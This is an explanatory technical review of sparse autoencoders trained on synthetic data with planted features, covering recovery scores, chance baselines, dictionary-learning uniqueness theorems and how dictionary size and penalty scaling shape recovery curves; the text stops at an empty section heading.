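# Dictionary size and training seeds in sparse autoencoders tested on data with a known number of features

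## Sparse autoencoders, planted features and how recovery is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those signals into parts that a person can interpret. Training produces a dictionary, which is a list of directions, a few of which add up to any given signal. Researchers have to choose the dictionary size, the number of directions in the list, without knowing how many parts the larger network uses. Training also starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can produce a different dictionary. Both problems are easier to study on synthetic data, because the experimenter put the parts in and knows how many there are.

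### Activations, directions and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers called an activation. In a language model, each layer produces one activation per token (a word or piece of a word). The activation is a vector with d dimensions, where d is often several hundred or a few thousand. Its individual entries, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input.

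One explanation is that a network's concepts, or features, correspond to directions in this space and need not line up with its individual entries. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the familiar case of word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction of its own. On this view an activation is a weighted sum:

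$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{G} a_i f_i$$

Here f_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is how strongly that feature is present, and most of the a_i are zero on any one input.

At most d directions can be at right angles to one another in d dimensions. A network can represent more than d features if their directions overlap slightly, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This overlap causes interference. For example, if two features in a plane have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), an activation that contains only the second, at strength 1, has a component of 0.8 along the first. The overlaps can be far smaller in many dimensions, and they seldom matter when features are sparse (rarely active), because two overlapping features are seldom active together.

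Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they made the features sparse, it began to store extra ones in superposition. They call it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks, and most SAE research treats superposition in real networks as a working assumption.

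### The autoencoder and its seed

Training an SAE amounts to running the sum above backwards: from many examples of x alone, find the directions and the strengths. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the network in its usual form, which in the letters used here is

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_{j=1}^{J} z_j w_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

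The first equation, the encoder, turns the activation into J numbers, one for each latent (hidden unit), and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The second, the decoder, multiplies each latent's number z_j by that latent's direction w_j and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The J directions are the dictionary, and J is its size. The b terms are constant offsets that training also adjusts.

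The older way to make z sparse is an L1 penalty. Here σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |z_j|$$

averaged over the data. The first term punishes a bad reconstruction, and the second charges for every unit of latent activation at a price λ. Training could escape the charge by shrinking every z_j and lengthening the matching w_j. To close that loophole Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, hold each dictionary direction at length one. The penalty has another side effect that no rescaling cures. Suppose a single latent already points exactly along a feature of strength a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, whose minimum lies at z = a − λ/2, so the latent reads low even when its direction is perfect.

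The encoder of a TopK SAE computes all J latent values, keeps the k largest and zeroes the rest. Training minimises the reconstruction error with no sparsity penalty, though it sometimes includes an extra term that revives dead latents (latents that no longer activate on any input). The choice of k therefore directly sets the number of active latents, called L0 when averaged over inputs. With an L1 penalty, L0 depends on λ in a way that is hard to predict, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to build a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a target. A common variant of TopK, BatchTopK, keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

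The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, chiefly the initial values of the weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, isolated the effect of these initial values by training their SAEs on the same data in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. The seed can matter because the loss is not convex. It has many local minima, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

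The order of the latents also depends on the seed. Swapping latents 5 and 900, along with their encoder rows and decoder columns, doesn't change the function the SAE computes. Two runs might therefore learn identical dictionaries that look nothing alike when compared entry by entry, so every score of agreement has to pair up the directions first.

### Planted features

An SAE has recovered the features if its directions w_j coincide with the true directions f_i. On a language model nobody has a list of the f_i, so researchers fall back on indirect evidence. The most common is explained variance, the share of the data's variance that the reconstruction captures:

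$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain much of the variance in its data with a wrong dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained a BatchTopK SAE on data with 3,200 known features. It explained about two thirds of the variance but matched only three of the features. They also tested indirect measures on real language models by comparing ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had tied to random values. The altered versions scored 0.87 on an automated interpretability test, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that edits the model's behaviour through the latents. A dictionary whose directions have barely moved from a random start can evidently pass such tests, so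 researchers can check recovery itself only on synthetic data.

The recipe for such data is short:

1. Draw G vectors of d random Gaussian numbers and scale each to length one. These are the planted features, spread evenly over all directions.
2. For each data point, switch on about k of them at random.
3. Draw a strength for each active feature.
4. Multiply each active feature by its strength and add up the results to get x.

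Repeat steps 2 to 4 for as many data points as training needs, and give the SAE nothing but the sums.

Planted data differs between experiments. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) use it to study whether different seeds agree, and they switch on exactly k features per data point. In their smallest setting, d is 8, G is 16 and k is 3. Korznikov and colleagues plant 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and switch each on independently with probability 0.00625, so 20 are active on average. They draw strengths from a log-normal distribution, which makes all of them positive and a few large. In another version, some features are thousands of times more common than others.

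Chanin and Garriga-Alonso work at a larger scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. They add correlations and a hierarchy in which some features can occur only alongside a parent feature. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the simpler setup of independent features with equal probabilities, and varies G from 4 to 16 times d.

The check applies only to data the experimenter built. Planted data are weighted sums of features by construction, and real activations may not be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe their benchmark as a lower bound, since a method that fails when the weighted-sum assumption is true is unlikely to work where it is doubtful. Success on planted data is weaker evidence of how a method will perform on real activations.

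### Scoring a match

All the usual scores are based on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For vectors of length one, this equals their dot product. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) takes each planted feature, finds the latent whose direction comes closest, and averages these best values:

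$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \max_{j}\, \cos(f_i, w_j)$$

Nothing stops one latent from being the best match for several planted features. The mean correlation coefficient forbids that. Song and colleagues define it for any two dictionaries A and B as

$$\text{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} |\cos(a_i, b_j)|, \qquad n = \min(|A|, |B|)$$

where M runs over all one-to-one pairings of n directions. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing efficiently. The absolute value means that a direction and its exact opposite count as the same. When A is the learned dictionary and B the planted one, the score is GT-MCC, for ground truth. When A and B are two dictionaries of equal size that differ only in their seed, it is PW-MCC, for pairwise. Because PW-MCC needs no planted features, researchers can compute it on a real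 language model too.

A case small enough to do by hand shows how far the scores can diverge. Plant the two features from earlier, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.8, 0.6), and suppose that training returns w₁ = (0.96, 0.28) and w₂ = (0, 1). The cosines are:

| | w₁ = (0.96, 0.28) | w₂ = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ = (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |
| f₂ = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.936 | 0.6 |

Both planted features find their best match in w₁, so MMCS is (0.96 + 0.936)/2 = 0.948. This score is near-perfect even though w₁ lies between the two features, about 16 degrees from f₁ and 21 from f₂, and w₂ is 53 degrees from its nearest feature. GT-MCC pairs each feature with a different latent. Pairing f₁ with w₁ and f₂ with w₂ gives a total similarity of 1.56, while the opposite pairing gives 0.936. GT-MCC is half the larger total, or 0.78.

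Suppose a second seed returns the same two latents in the opposite order. PW-MCC is then exactly 1, although neither run has found the planted features. Agreement between seeds is evidence of recovery only if failed runs tend to differ from one another.

On language models, the choice of pairing rule seems to matter much less than this example suggests. Paulo and Belrose found that one-to-one pairing and the nearest-neighbour rule gave the great majority of latents the same partner. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents matched under the two rules, where 1 means identical sets. But these comparisons were between learned dictionaries of similar size, and the rules measure different things when J and G differ.

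Song and colleagues call the case J = G matched, J > G redundant and J < G compressive. In the compressive case, GT-MCC averages over J pairs, so a dictionary of 80 latents that perfectly captured 80 out of 800 planted features would score 1. Its MMCS would be low because MMCS averages over all 800 features. In the redundant case, neither score counts the surplus latents, whether dead, duplicate or noise.

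All of these scores also use only the decoder, so they test whether a latent points in the right direction, not whether it activates when its feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a latent in a TopK SAE can learn the correct direction but fail to activate because other latents keep taking the k available slots. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that similarity in direction and similarity in activation are independent in principle, even when the SAE reconstructs its input exactly. For instance, two latents can share a direction but never activate together if each activates on a different half of the inputs that contain a feature.

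With planted data, this can also be tested directly, because the experimenter knows when each feature was on. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports such a score beside GT-MCC. It treats each latent as a detector for its best-correlated feature and computes the F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects.

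### The chance level

An SAE that has learned nothing still scores above zero, because the nearest-match rule picks the direction closest to each planted feature, and among thousands of random directions, one will point roughly towards that feature by chance.

The size of the effect follows from the geometry of random vectors. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/d, as *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives for an unrelated problem in text search. When d is large its distribution is close to a normal curve, so the probability that it exceeds some value t is very roughly exp(−dt²/2). With J random directions, the expected number above t is J·exp(−dt²/2). That number falls to one at

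$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln J}{d}}$$

which is therefore about where the best match should lie. For J = 4,096 and d = 128 it gives √(2 × 8.32/128) ≈ 0.36.

The rule of thumb gives slightly high values. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) derives the limiting distributions of the smallest angle among many random vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give an exact formula for the best absolute cosine at any d and J, which puts the average at about 0.33 in this example. They also offer a shortcut, √(ln J/d), which lacks the factor of 2 and gives 0.11 for their benchmark, where the exact formula gives 0.15. The rule of thumb is inaccurate in very few dimensions. For 16 directions in 8 dimensions, it gives 0.83, while the exact average is 0.68.

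Applied to the planted set-ups above, with as many random directions as planted features, the exact formula gives these values for the average best match:

| Planted data | d | G | Best match by chance (J = G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, smallest setting | 8 | 16 | 0.68 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 0.36 |
| *Beyond SAEs* | 768 | 3,072 to 12,288 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 0.15 |

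Chance GT-MCC is somewhat lower than these figures because each random direction can be matched to only one feature, but it also rises as d shrinks. A score of 0.65 would be strong evidence of learning in 768 dimensions but almost no evidence of it in 8.

The baseline depends less on the dictionary size J than on d, because J enters through a logarithm, but the baseline still rises as J grows. With d = 128, raising J from 512 to 65,536 lifts the rule-of-thumb value from 0.31 to 0.42. Part of any rise in MMCS with dictionary size is therefore present before training.

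An average score can also be ambiguous. In the setting of Korznikov and colleagues, an MMCS of 0.68 could mean that the SAE found half of the features exactly and left the other half at chance, or that it found all of them badly. They therefore look at the best cosine for each planted feature separately. Using a threshold of 0.8, more than twice the average for a random dictionary, they count three matches in 3,200.

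## What theory says about recovering a dictionary

A GT-MCC score measures how close one training run came to the planted features, but not whether the data determine those features or whether some other dictionary would fit equally well. That question belongs to dictionary learning, the general problem of finding a set of directions such that each data point can be rebuilt from a few of them. Mathematicians had largely answered it before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Much less is known about whether training an SAE finds the right dictionary when only one fits the data.

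### The spark condition

The code of an activation is the list of strengths of all the features, and it is k-sparse if at most k of them differ from zero. A dictionary W satisfies the spark condition at level k if no two different k-sparse codes give the same activation:

$$Wu = Wv \;\Rightarrow\; u = v \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } u, v$$

If the condition fails, even someone who knows the dictionary can't always tell which features are active. For example, if we add f₃ = (0, 1) to the earlier features f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.8, 0.6), the activation (0.8, 0.6) could be either f₂ at strength 1 or 0.8 f₁ + 0.6 f₃. These three features satisfy the condition at k = 1 but not at k = 2. At k = 1, the second combination is ruled out because it uses two features.

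Every activation has at most one k-sparse code exactly when every set of 2k dictionary columns is linearly independent. If some 2k columns are dependent, a weighted sum of them equals zero with weights that are not all zero. Moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse codes for the same activation. Conversely, two different k-sparse codes for the same activation differ in at most 2k places, so their difference gives a linear dependence among at most 2k columns. Since at most d vectors in d dimensions can be linearly independent, d must be at least 2k.

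Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every matrix satisfies the condition once d reaches 2k, so planted features drawn from a Gaussian satisfy it with probability one. Checking a particular matrix is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the matrix grows. The smallest setting of Song and colleagues has d = 8 and k = 3, so d exceeds 2k by two.

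### The uniqueness theorem

Song and colleagues argue from the spark condition to agreement between seeds, and the theorem they use comes from Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*. For any J and k, the theorem provides a fixed set of

$$N = k\binom{J}{k}^2$$

k-sparse codes with the following property. Take any dictionary of size J that satisfies the spark condition, and use it to turn these codes into activations. If a second dictionary of the same size also rebuilds every activation exactly from k-sparse codes, then the two dictionaries are identical up to the order of their columns and the scale of each one.

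The case k = 1 shows why. Each activation is then a multiple of one feature, and the rival dictionary must reconstruct it from one column, so some column is parallel to that feature. Two features can't share a column, because they would then be parallel to each other, which the spark condition rules out. The J features therefore match the J columns one to one.

For larger k, the proof works by counting supports, where a support is the set of features active in one code. There are C(J, k) possible supports, and the construction puts k·C(J, k) samples on each. The rival dictionary also has only C(J, k) supports, so at least k samples from each original support must share a rival support. These k samples span the original support's k-dimensional subspace, so the rival's k columns span it too. Once all the subspaces agree, their intersections give the individual features. For example, when k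 = 2, the plane through f₁ and f₂ meets the plane through f₁ and f₃ only along f₁.

Hillar and Sommer require the spark condition only of the dictionary that generated the data. Earlier work also required it of any alternative dictionary that fits the data, and Hillar and Sommer present dropping that assumption as their advance. Song and colleagues' version again requires it of both dictionaries, so they argue that training gives a TopK SAE a dictionary that satisfies it. On planted data that argument is unnecessary, because the planted dictionary already satisfies the condition and Hillar and Sommer don't require it of the learned one.

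### How many samples the theorem needs

For J = 16 and k = 3 there are 560 supports, and the formula gives 3 × 560² = 940,800 samples. Song and colleagues used 50,000, which is enough under a second theorem by Hillar and Sommer. For a given dictionary, k + 1 samples on each support are enough with probability one, provided the strengths are random, for a total of 4 × 560 = 2,240. When 50,000 samples fall on 560 supports at random, each support receives about 89, so the small experiment has ample data.

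| Planted data | Supports | Samples, fixed construction | Samples, random strengths | Samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 16, k = 3 | 560 | 940,800 | 2,240 | 50,000 |
| G = 80, k = 8 | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 6.7 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 50,000 |

This isn't true of the larger experiments, where Song and colleagues plant 80 or more features and activate eight at a time. Their 50,000 samples cover at most one in 580,000 of the possible supports. The gap is even larger for a dictionary of the size used on language models, which has about 10⁹⁹ possible supports when J = 16,384 and k = 32.

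These counts are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning succeeds in computer experiments with less data than their bounds require. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that the data need not cover every support. It is enough to cover a family of supports in which each feature is the only one common to all the supports that contain it. For 64 features and k = 8, arranging the features in an 8 × 8 grid gives 16 such supports, the 8 rows and 8 columns. Their proof still requires a very large number of samples for each support, although they report that a fraction of that number was enough in small simulations. Recovery with 80 features and 50,000 samples would therefore be consistent with these results, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

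### Whether a TopK SAE meets the conditions

Song and colleagues claim that training pushes a TopK SAE towards meeting all the theorem's conditions. The TopK rule makes the codes k-sparse by construction, and minimising the loss drives the reconstruction error towards zero. For the spark condition, they use what they call the round-trip property, which means that when the decoder turns any k-sparse code into an activation, the encoder turns that activation back into the same code. An SAE with this property must satisfy the spark condition, because if two different k-sparse codes gave the same activation, the encoder could return only one of them.

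Song and colleagues then prove that an SAE has the round-trip property if it has zero error on its training data and every k-sparse code is the encoder's output for some training example. No finite dataset can meet the second condition, because strengths are real numbers and there are infinitely many codes. They acknowledge that this condition holds only approximately and rely on diverse data to come close.

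There is a harder obstacle, which more data would not remove. Suppose k is at least 2, and let e_i be the encoder's weights for latent i. On an activation made of latent i's direction at strength s and latent j's direction at strength t, latent i takes the value

$$z_i = s\,(e_i \cdot w_i) + t\,(e_i \cdot w_j) + b_i$$

where b_i collects the constant offsets. The round-trip property requires this to equal s whatever s and t are. Then e_i · w_i must be 1, and e_i · w_j must be 0 for every other latent j. Written for all latents at once, this is

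$$W_{\text{enc}} W_{\text{dec}} = I_J$$

with I_J the J × J identity matrix. The product on the left passes through d dimensions, so its rank is at most d, while the identity has rank J. The equation has no solution when J > d. For the version that Song and colleagues analyse, where the encoder reuses the decoder's directions, it would force all the directions to be at right angles.

The round-trip property is therefore impossible in the overcomplete case (J > d), which SAEs are designed for. Zero error on matched planted data with enough samples is also impossible, because the learned dictionary would then equal the planted one by the uniqueness theorem, and the codes would have to be the planted codes by the spark condition, which again requires the impossible equation. In the smallest experiment, where J is 16 and d is 8, the TopK SAEs still reached a GT-MCC of about 0.97, but they can't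 have done so by satisfying the theorem exactly.

An approximate version might apply. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that if a dictionary of the right size rebuilds every sample to within a small error ε, each of its columns lies within C·ε of a planted feature, after reordering and rescaling. The constant C grows as the planted dictionary comes closer to breaking the spark condition. They give a formula for C but no efficient way to compute it in general. The bound also depends on the largest error over all samples, whereas training minimises the average error. The result therefore makes the good score less surprising but does not predict it.

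### Dictionaries of the wrong size

Hillar and Sommer compare dictionaries of equal size. Garfinkle and Hillar drop that restriction, so their result is more useful when G is unknown. They show that a dictionary with J < G cannot rebuild all the data to within a small enough error using k-sparse codes. In principle, then, the error cannot reach zero until J reaches G. An SAE's encoder adds error that remains even then, so the change at J = G would be less sharp on a real training curve.

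When J is larger than G, some of the planted features must still appear in the dictionary. Let r be the number of supports that contain each feature, in a family of the kind described above. If J(r − 1) < Gr and there is enough data, the dictionary contains at least

$$G - (r-1)(J-G)$$

of the planted features, up to the error. With k = 1, r can be 1, and the guarantee covers all G features however large J is. With k of 2 or more, r must be at least 2, because a feature with a single support shares it with k − 1 others. The best possible guarantee is then 2G − J features. For 80 planted features that means 60 at J = 100, 40 at J = 120 and none at J = 160, which is exactly the size Song and colleagues chose for their redundant experiment.

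The theorem describes the worst dictionary that fits the data. A typical one may contain many more of the planted features, and the theorem does not determine which dictionary training would find.

### The optimum of the SAE loss

The uniqueness theorems apply to any method that produces sparse codes with a small enough error. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead study the SAE loss itself in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They use a simplified SAE that has no offsets or L1 penalty and whose encoder reuses the decoder's directions. They conclude that SAEs generally do not fully recover the planted features unless those features are extremely sparse.

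The failure they describe concerns the strengths of features. They prove that if J is at least G and the planted features have a suitable geometry, the planted dictionary minimises the loss. An SAE at that minimum would have a perfect GT-MCC, but its latent values can still be wrong. In one of their examples, the planted features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are active at strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the three latents take the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which is the strongest, therefore looks weaker than the first, which is the weakest, and the third appears inactive.

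No method could have done better on that activation, because the last two features point in opposite directions and a strength of 0.2 on one of them alone gives the same sum. Three features are active in two dimensions, far outside the spark condition. The example therefore mixes a limit of SAEs with a loss of information. The limit specific to SAEs is that a single linear layer cannot cancel the overlap between more than d directions, as argued above.

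Their positive result is that the planted dictionary becomes optimal, with correct latent values, in the limit where the features are so sparse that almost no input contains two of them. They prove that this optimum is unique only for J = G. The theorem also assumes that no two planted features have a positive cosine. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, and random directions typically don't. Their synthetic test violates the assumption because it uses 200 features in 20 dimensions. Even so, the average number of planted features that activated a given latent fell clearly as they made the features sparser, which suggests that the trend doesn't depend on the exact geometry.

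The theorem's "extremely sparse" condition requires that only about one feature be active at once. In the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, each feature is off about 99.8% of the time on average, but there are so many features that about 34 are active at once.

### Wrong dictionaries with low loss

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow the encoder and decoder to differ, as they do in most SAEs. They approximate the true loss by summing the errors on each feature when it appears alone. The approximation is off by at most C·m², where m bounds the average number of active features and C is the largest squared error on any input. It is good only when m is well below one, the same narrow range as for the positive result of Cui and colleagues.

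Within that range, the approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE rebuilds each planted feature on its own. Tang and colleagues point out that many solutions satisfy this condition when J > G, and some contain none of the planted features. They give an example of an SAE with near-zero loss whose decoder directions are all rotated away from the four features in the data.

This seems to contradict the uniqueness theorem, which at k = 1 guarantees every feature at any J. The difference lies in how many latents may be active. A small example, with two features at right angles and non-negative strengths, needs no surplus latents at all:

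| | Encoder weights | Decoder direction | Value on f₁ = (1, 0) | Value on f₂ = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | (2, 1) | (2/3, −1/3) | 2 | 1 |
| Latent 2 | (1, 2) | (−1/3, 2/3) | 1 | 2 |

For f₁ the decoder returns 2 × (2/3, −1/3) + 1 × (−1/3, 2/3) = (1, 0), and it rebuilds f₂ exactly too. The loss is zero, although both decoder directions are about 27 degrees from the features they should match and both latents are active on every input that contains either feature. A TopK SAE with k = 1 could not reach zero loss this way, because it would have to rebuild each feature from a single latent pointing along that feature. Low loss is evidence of recovery only if the SAE's codes are about as sparse as the planted ones.

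Even with the right J and the right k, training can stop at a wrong dictionary. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features at right angles, two latents and k = 1. Latent 1 has encoder weights (1, 1) and decoder direction (1/2, 1/2), so it activates for both features and reconstructs each as their midpoint. Latent 2 is dead, meaning it never activates, so it gets no gradient. The squared error is 1/2 per feature, and the correct dictionary would bring it to 0. The gradient for latent 1 is also zero, because the decoder is the best one for this encoder, and the encoder is the best one for this decoder as long as the same latents stay active. Tang and colleagues use this example to explain why resetting dead latents during training helps.

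Training could escape the point in this example. If latent 1's encoder and decoder turn together from the midpoint towards f₁, the loss stays at exactly 1, and once latent 1 points along f₁ alone, latent 2 can learn f₂. The noise of training on random batches could carry an SAE along this flat stretch. Tang and colleagues prove that such points exist, but not how often training ends at one. Their proposed remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to directions already known to be features, so it requires a reliable supply of such directions.

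### Training with more latents than features

The guarantees above get weaker as J grows past G. But in practice, Sulam, You and Zhu (2020) found in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning* that searching over dictionaries larger than the one that generated the data can make the planted dictionary easier to recover, and that this holds for different dictionary-learning algorithms. They also prove a bound on recovery in terms of the error on the training data, the gap between that error and the error on new data, and a quantity that depends on the model.

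The two results are compatible because Garfinkle and Hillar bound the worst dictionary that fits the data, and extra columns allow more bad fits, while Sulam and colleagues study what training finds. Extra columns probably help training because they start in more random directions, so each planted feature is more likely to have a column that starts nearby and can move onto it. In the two-latent example, a third latent that started close to f₂ could have learned it.

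The larger dictionary also contains columns that match no planted feature, and a user who doesn't know the planted features can't directly pick out the ones that do. Sulam and colleagues therefore add a distillation step that extracts the correct atoms (columns) from the oversized dictionary, and they prove that it works. Since GT-MCC ignores surplus latents, a high score at J > G shows only that the features are somewhere in the dictionary. Finding them without knowing the planted features is a separate problem.

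Classical dictionary-learning methods usually solve a separate optimisation problem to find the code of each data point. An SAE computes the code in one pass through a linear layer, which cannot cancel the overlaps between features. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether extra latents help an SAE as much as they help the classical methods.

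## Recovery curves when dictionary size is varied against a known feature count

In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, ran the first experiment to vary an SAE's size against a known number of features. They generated data from 512 random features in 256 dimensions. About five features were active in each data point, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and some features were more common than others. They weren't sure that an SAE would find these features, because it might learn other directions that reconstructed the data just as well.

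Their SAE had a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and unit-length dictionary directions. They first set J = G = 512 and varied the penalty coefficient. MMCS was high for coefficients between about 0.03 and 0.3 and fell off on either side. When the penalty was too small, the SAE could still reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions, as in the two-latent example above.

The researchers then varied the dictionary size J relative to the number of planted features G. From J = G to J = 8G, or 512 to 4,096 latents, the SAE recovered almost all the planted features, and beyond that MMCS declined slowly. The worst-case guarantee of 2G − J recovered features falls to zero at 1,024 latents, yet the SAEs still recovered almost all of them at 4,096. The researchers concluded that a user who doesn't know G can choose too large a dictionary and lose little except computing time. They also used the sweep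 to test three indicators of the right dictionary size, including dead latents, that can be measured without planted features.

The data were easy, though, because interference between features was weak. A latent that reads an activation along its feature's direction also picks up interference from the other active features. With k active features of similar strength in d dimensions, this interference is typically about √(k/d) times the strength of one feature, because the overlap between two random directions has variance 1/d. For k = 5 and d = 256 that is 0.14. Readers pointed out at the time that two features per dimension was a favourable ratio, and the researchers agreed that real networks probably have stronger interference.

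### The penalty that seemed to depend on size

When Sharkey, Braun and Millidge varied the penalty and the dictionary size together, the region of good recovery formed a diagonal band. Larger dictionaries seemed to need larger penalties, so a user would have to search over both at once. Most of this pattern came from the way they had written the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{d}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\alpha}{J}\sum_{j}|z_j|$$

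Multiplying the loss by d doesn't change which SAE minimises it, and it turns the expression into the usual form with λ = αd/J. Each doubling of J therefore halves the penalty per unit of latent activation. With α = 0.1, λ is 0.05 at 512 latents and 0.006 at 4,096. To keep λ at 0.05 in the larger dictionary, α has to rise to 0.8.

Dividing by J was meant to keep the penalty from growing relative to the reconstruction error as latents were added. That would make sense if the number of active latents grew with J. But an SAE that has found the planted features needs about five latents per data point at any J, so as J grows, the sum of the activations stays the same and their average over all J latents shrinks.

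In 2023 Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who had replicated the planted-data experiments, extended the work to a small language model. Their collaborator Robert Huben noticed that the ratio of dictionary size to penalty coefficient was constant along the diagonal lines. When they stopped dividing the penalty by the dictionary size J, the lines became vertical, and one coefficient worked across a wide range of sizes.

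The artefact may also explain part of the 2022 curve's slow decline at very large dictionary sizes, because the penalty weakened as J grew. At J = 512, the working range of α from 0.03 to 0.3 corresponds to λ from 0.015 to 0.15. With α fixed at 0.1, λ would fall below that range before J reached 4G. The 2022 study raises the possibility of such an interaction, and also the concern that larger dictionaries take longer to converge. Its curve can't separate either effect from the effect of size itself.

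### How the score shapes the curve

Even with the penalty under control, the shape of a recovery curve depends on the score. Take the 2022 data (G = 512, d = 256) and imagine an ideal SAE. When J is below G, each latent matches a different planted feature exactly. When J is above G, the dictionary contains every planted feature and some surplus latents. At J = 256, half of the planted features score 1 under MMCS. The other half score only what chance gives them against 256 unrelated directions, about 0.18, so

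$$\text{MMCS} \approx \frac{256 \times 1 + 256 \times 0.18}{512} = 0.59$$

The rule of thumb for chance gives 0.60. GT-MCC is 1.0, because it counts only the 256 matched pairs. Working out the same scores for other sizes gives:

| J | MMCS, ideal SAE | GT-MCC, ideal SAE | Highest possible uniqueness | MMCS, random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 256 | 0.59 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
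| 512 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.22 |

MMCS rises until J reaches G and then stays flat, while GT-MCC is flat throughout. The uniqueness score, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use in their benchmark, falls once the dictionary is too large. Each latent is matched to its nearest planted feature, and the score is the number of different planted features matched, divided by J. There are only G planted features, so uniqueness can't exceed G/J.

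Uniqueness is a weak test of recovery, however, because random directions also tend to have different nearest features. If the nearest features of J random latents are spread evenly over the G planted ones, the expected uniqueness is about

$$\frac{G}{J}\left(1 - e^{-J/G}\right)$$

A random dictionary scores 0.63 when the number of latents J equals the number of features G. With the 4,096 latents and 16,384 features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, it scores 0.88 before any training. At J = 8G it scores 0.125, which is also the maximum, so the score cannot distinguish a perfect dictionary from a random one.

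A worse problem with MMCS is that, when J is below G, it can score a dictionary that blends features above one that recovers some of them exactly. Suppose each of the 256 latents points halfway between two planted features, so that together they cover all 512. Random directions in 256 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so each latent has a cosine of about 0.71 with both of its features. MMCS is then 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the dictionary that recovered 256 features exactly. GT-MCC ranks the two correctly, at 0.71 and 1.0. A rising MMCS curve below G could therefore mean that the SAE is finding more features or that it is blending more of them.

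Blending is a realistic outcome because it can lower a small dictionary's loss. For example, suppose an SAE without offsets has one latent, and the data has two orthogonal features, f₁ and f₂, each with strength 1. Each feature occurs alone with probability q, and both occur together with probability r. A latent along f₁ reconstructs f₁ exactly and misses f₂ entirely, so its expected squared error is q + r. A latent halfway between f₁ and f₂ has an error of 1/2 when either feature occurs alone and 0 when both occur, so its expected squared error is q, which is lower by r. Adding an offset removes this advantage if the two features are independent, but not if they tend to occur together.

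### Doubling the dictionary on harder data

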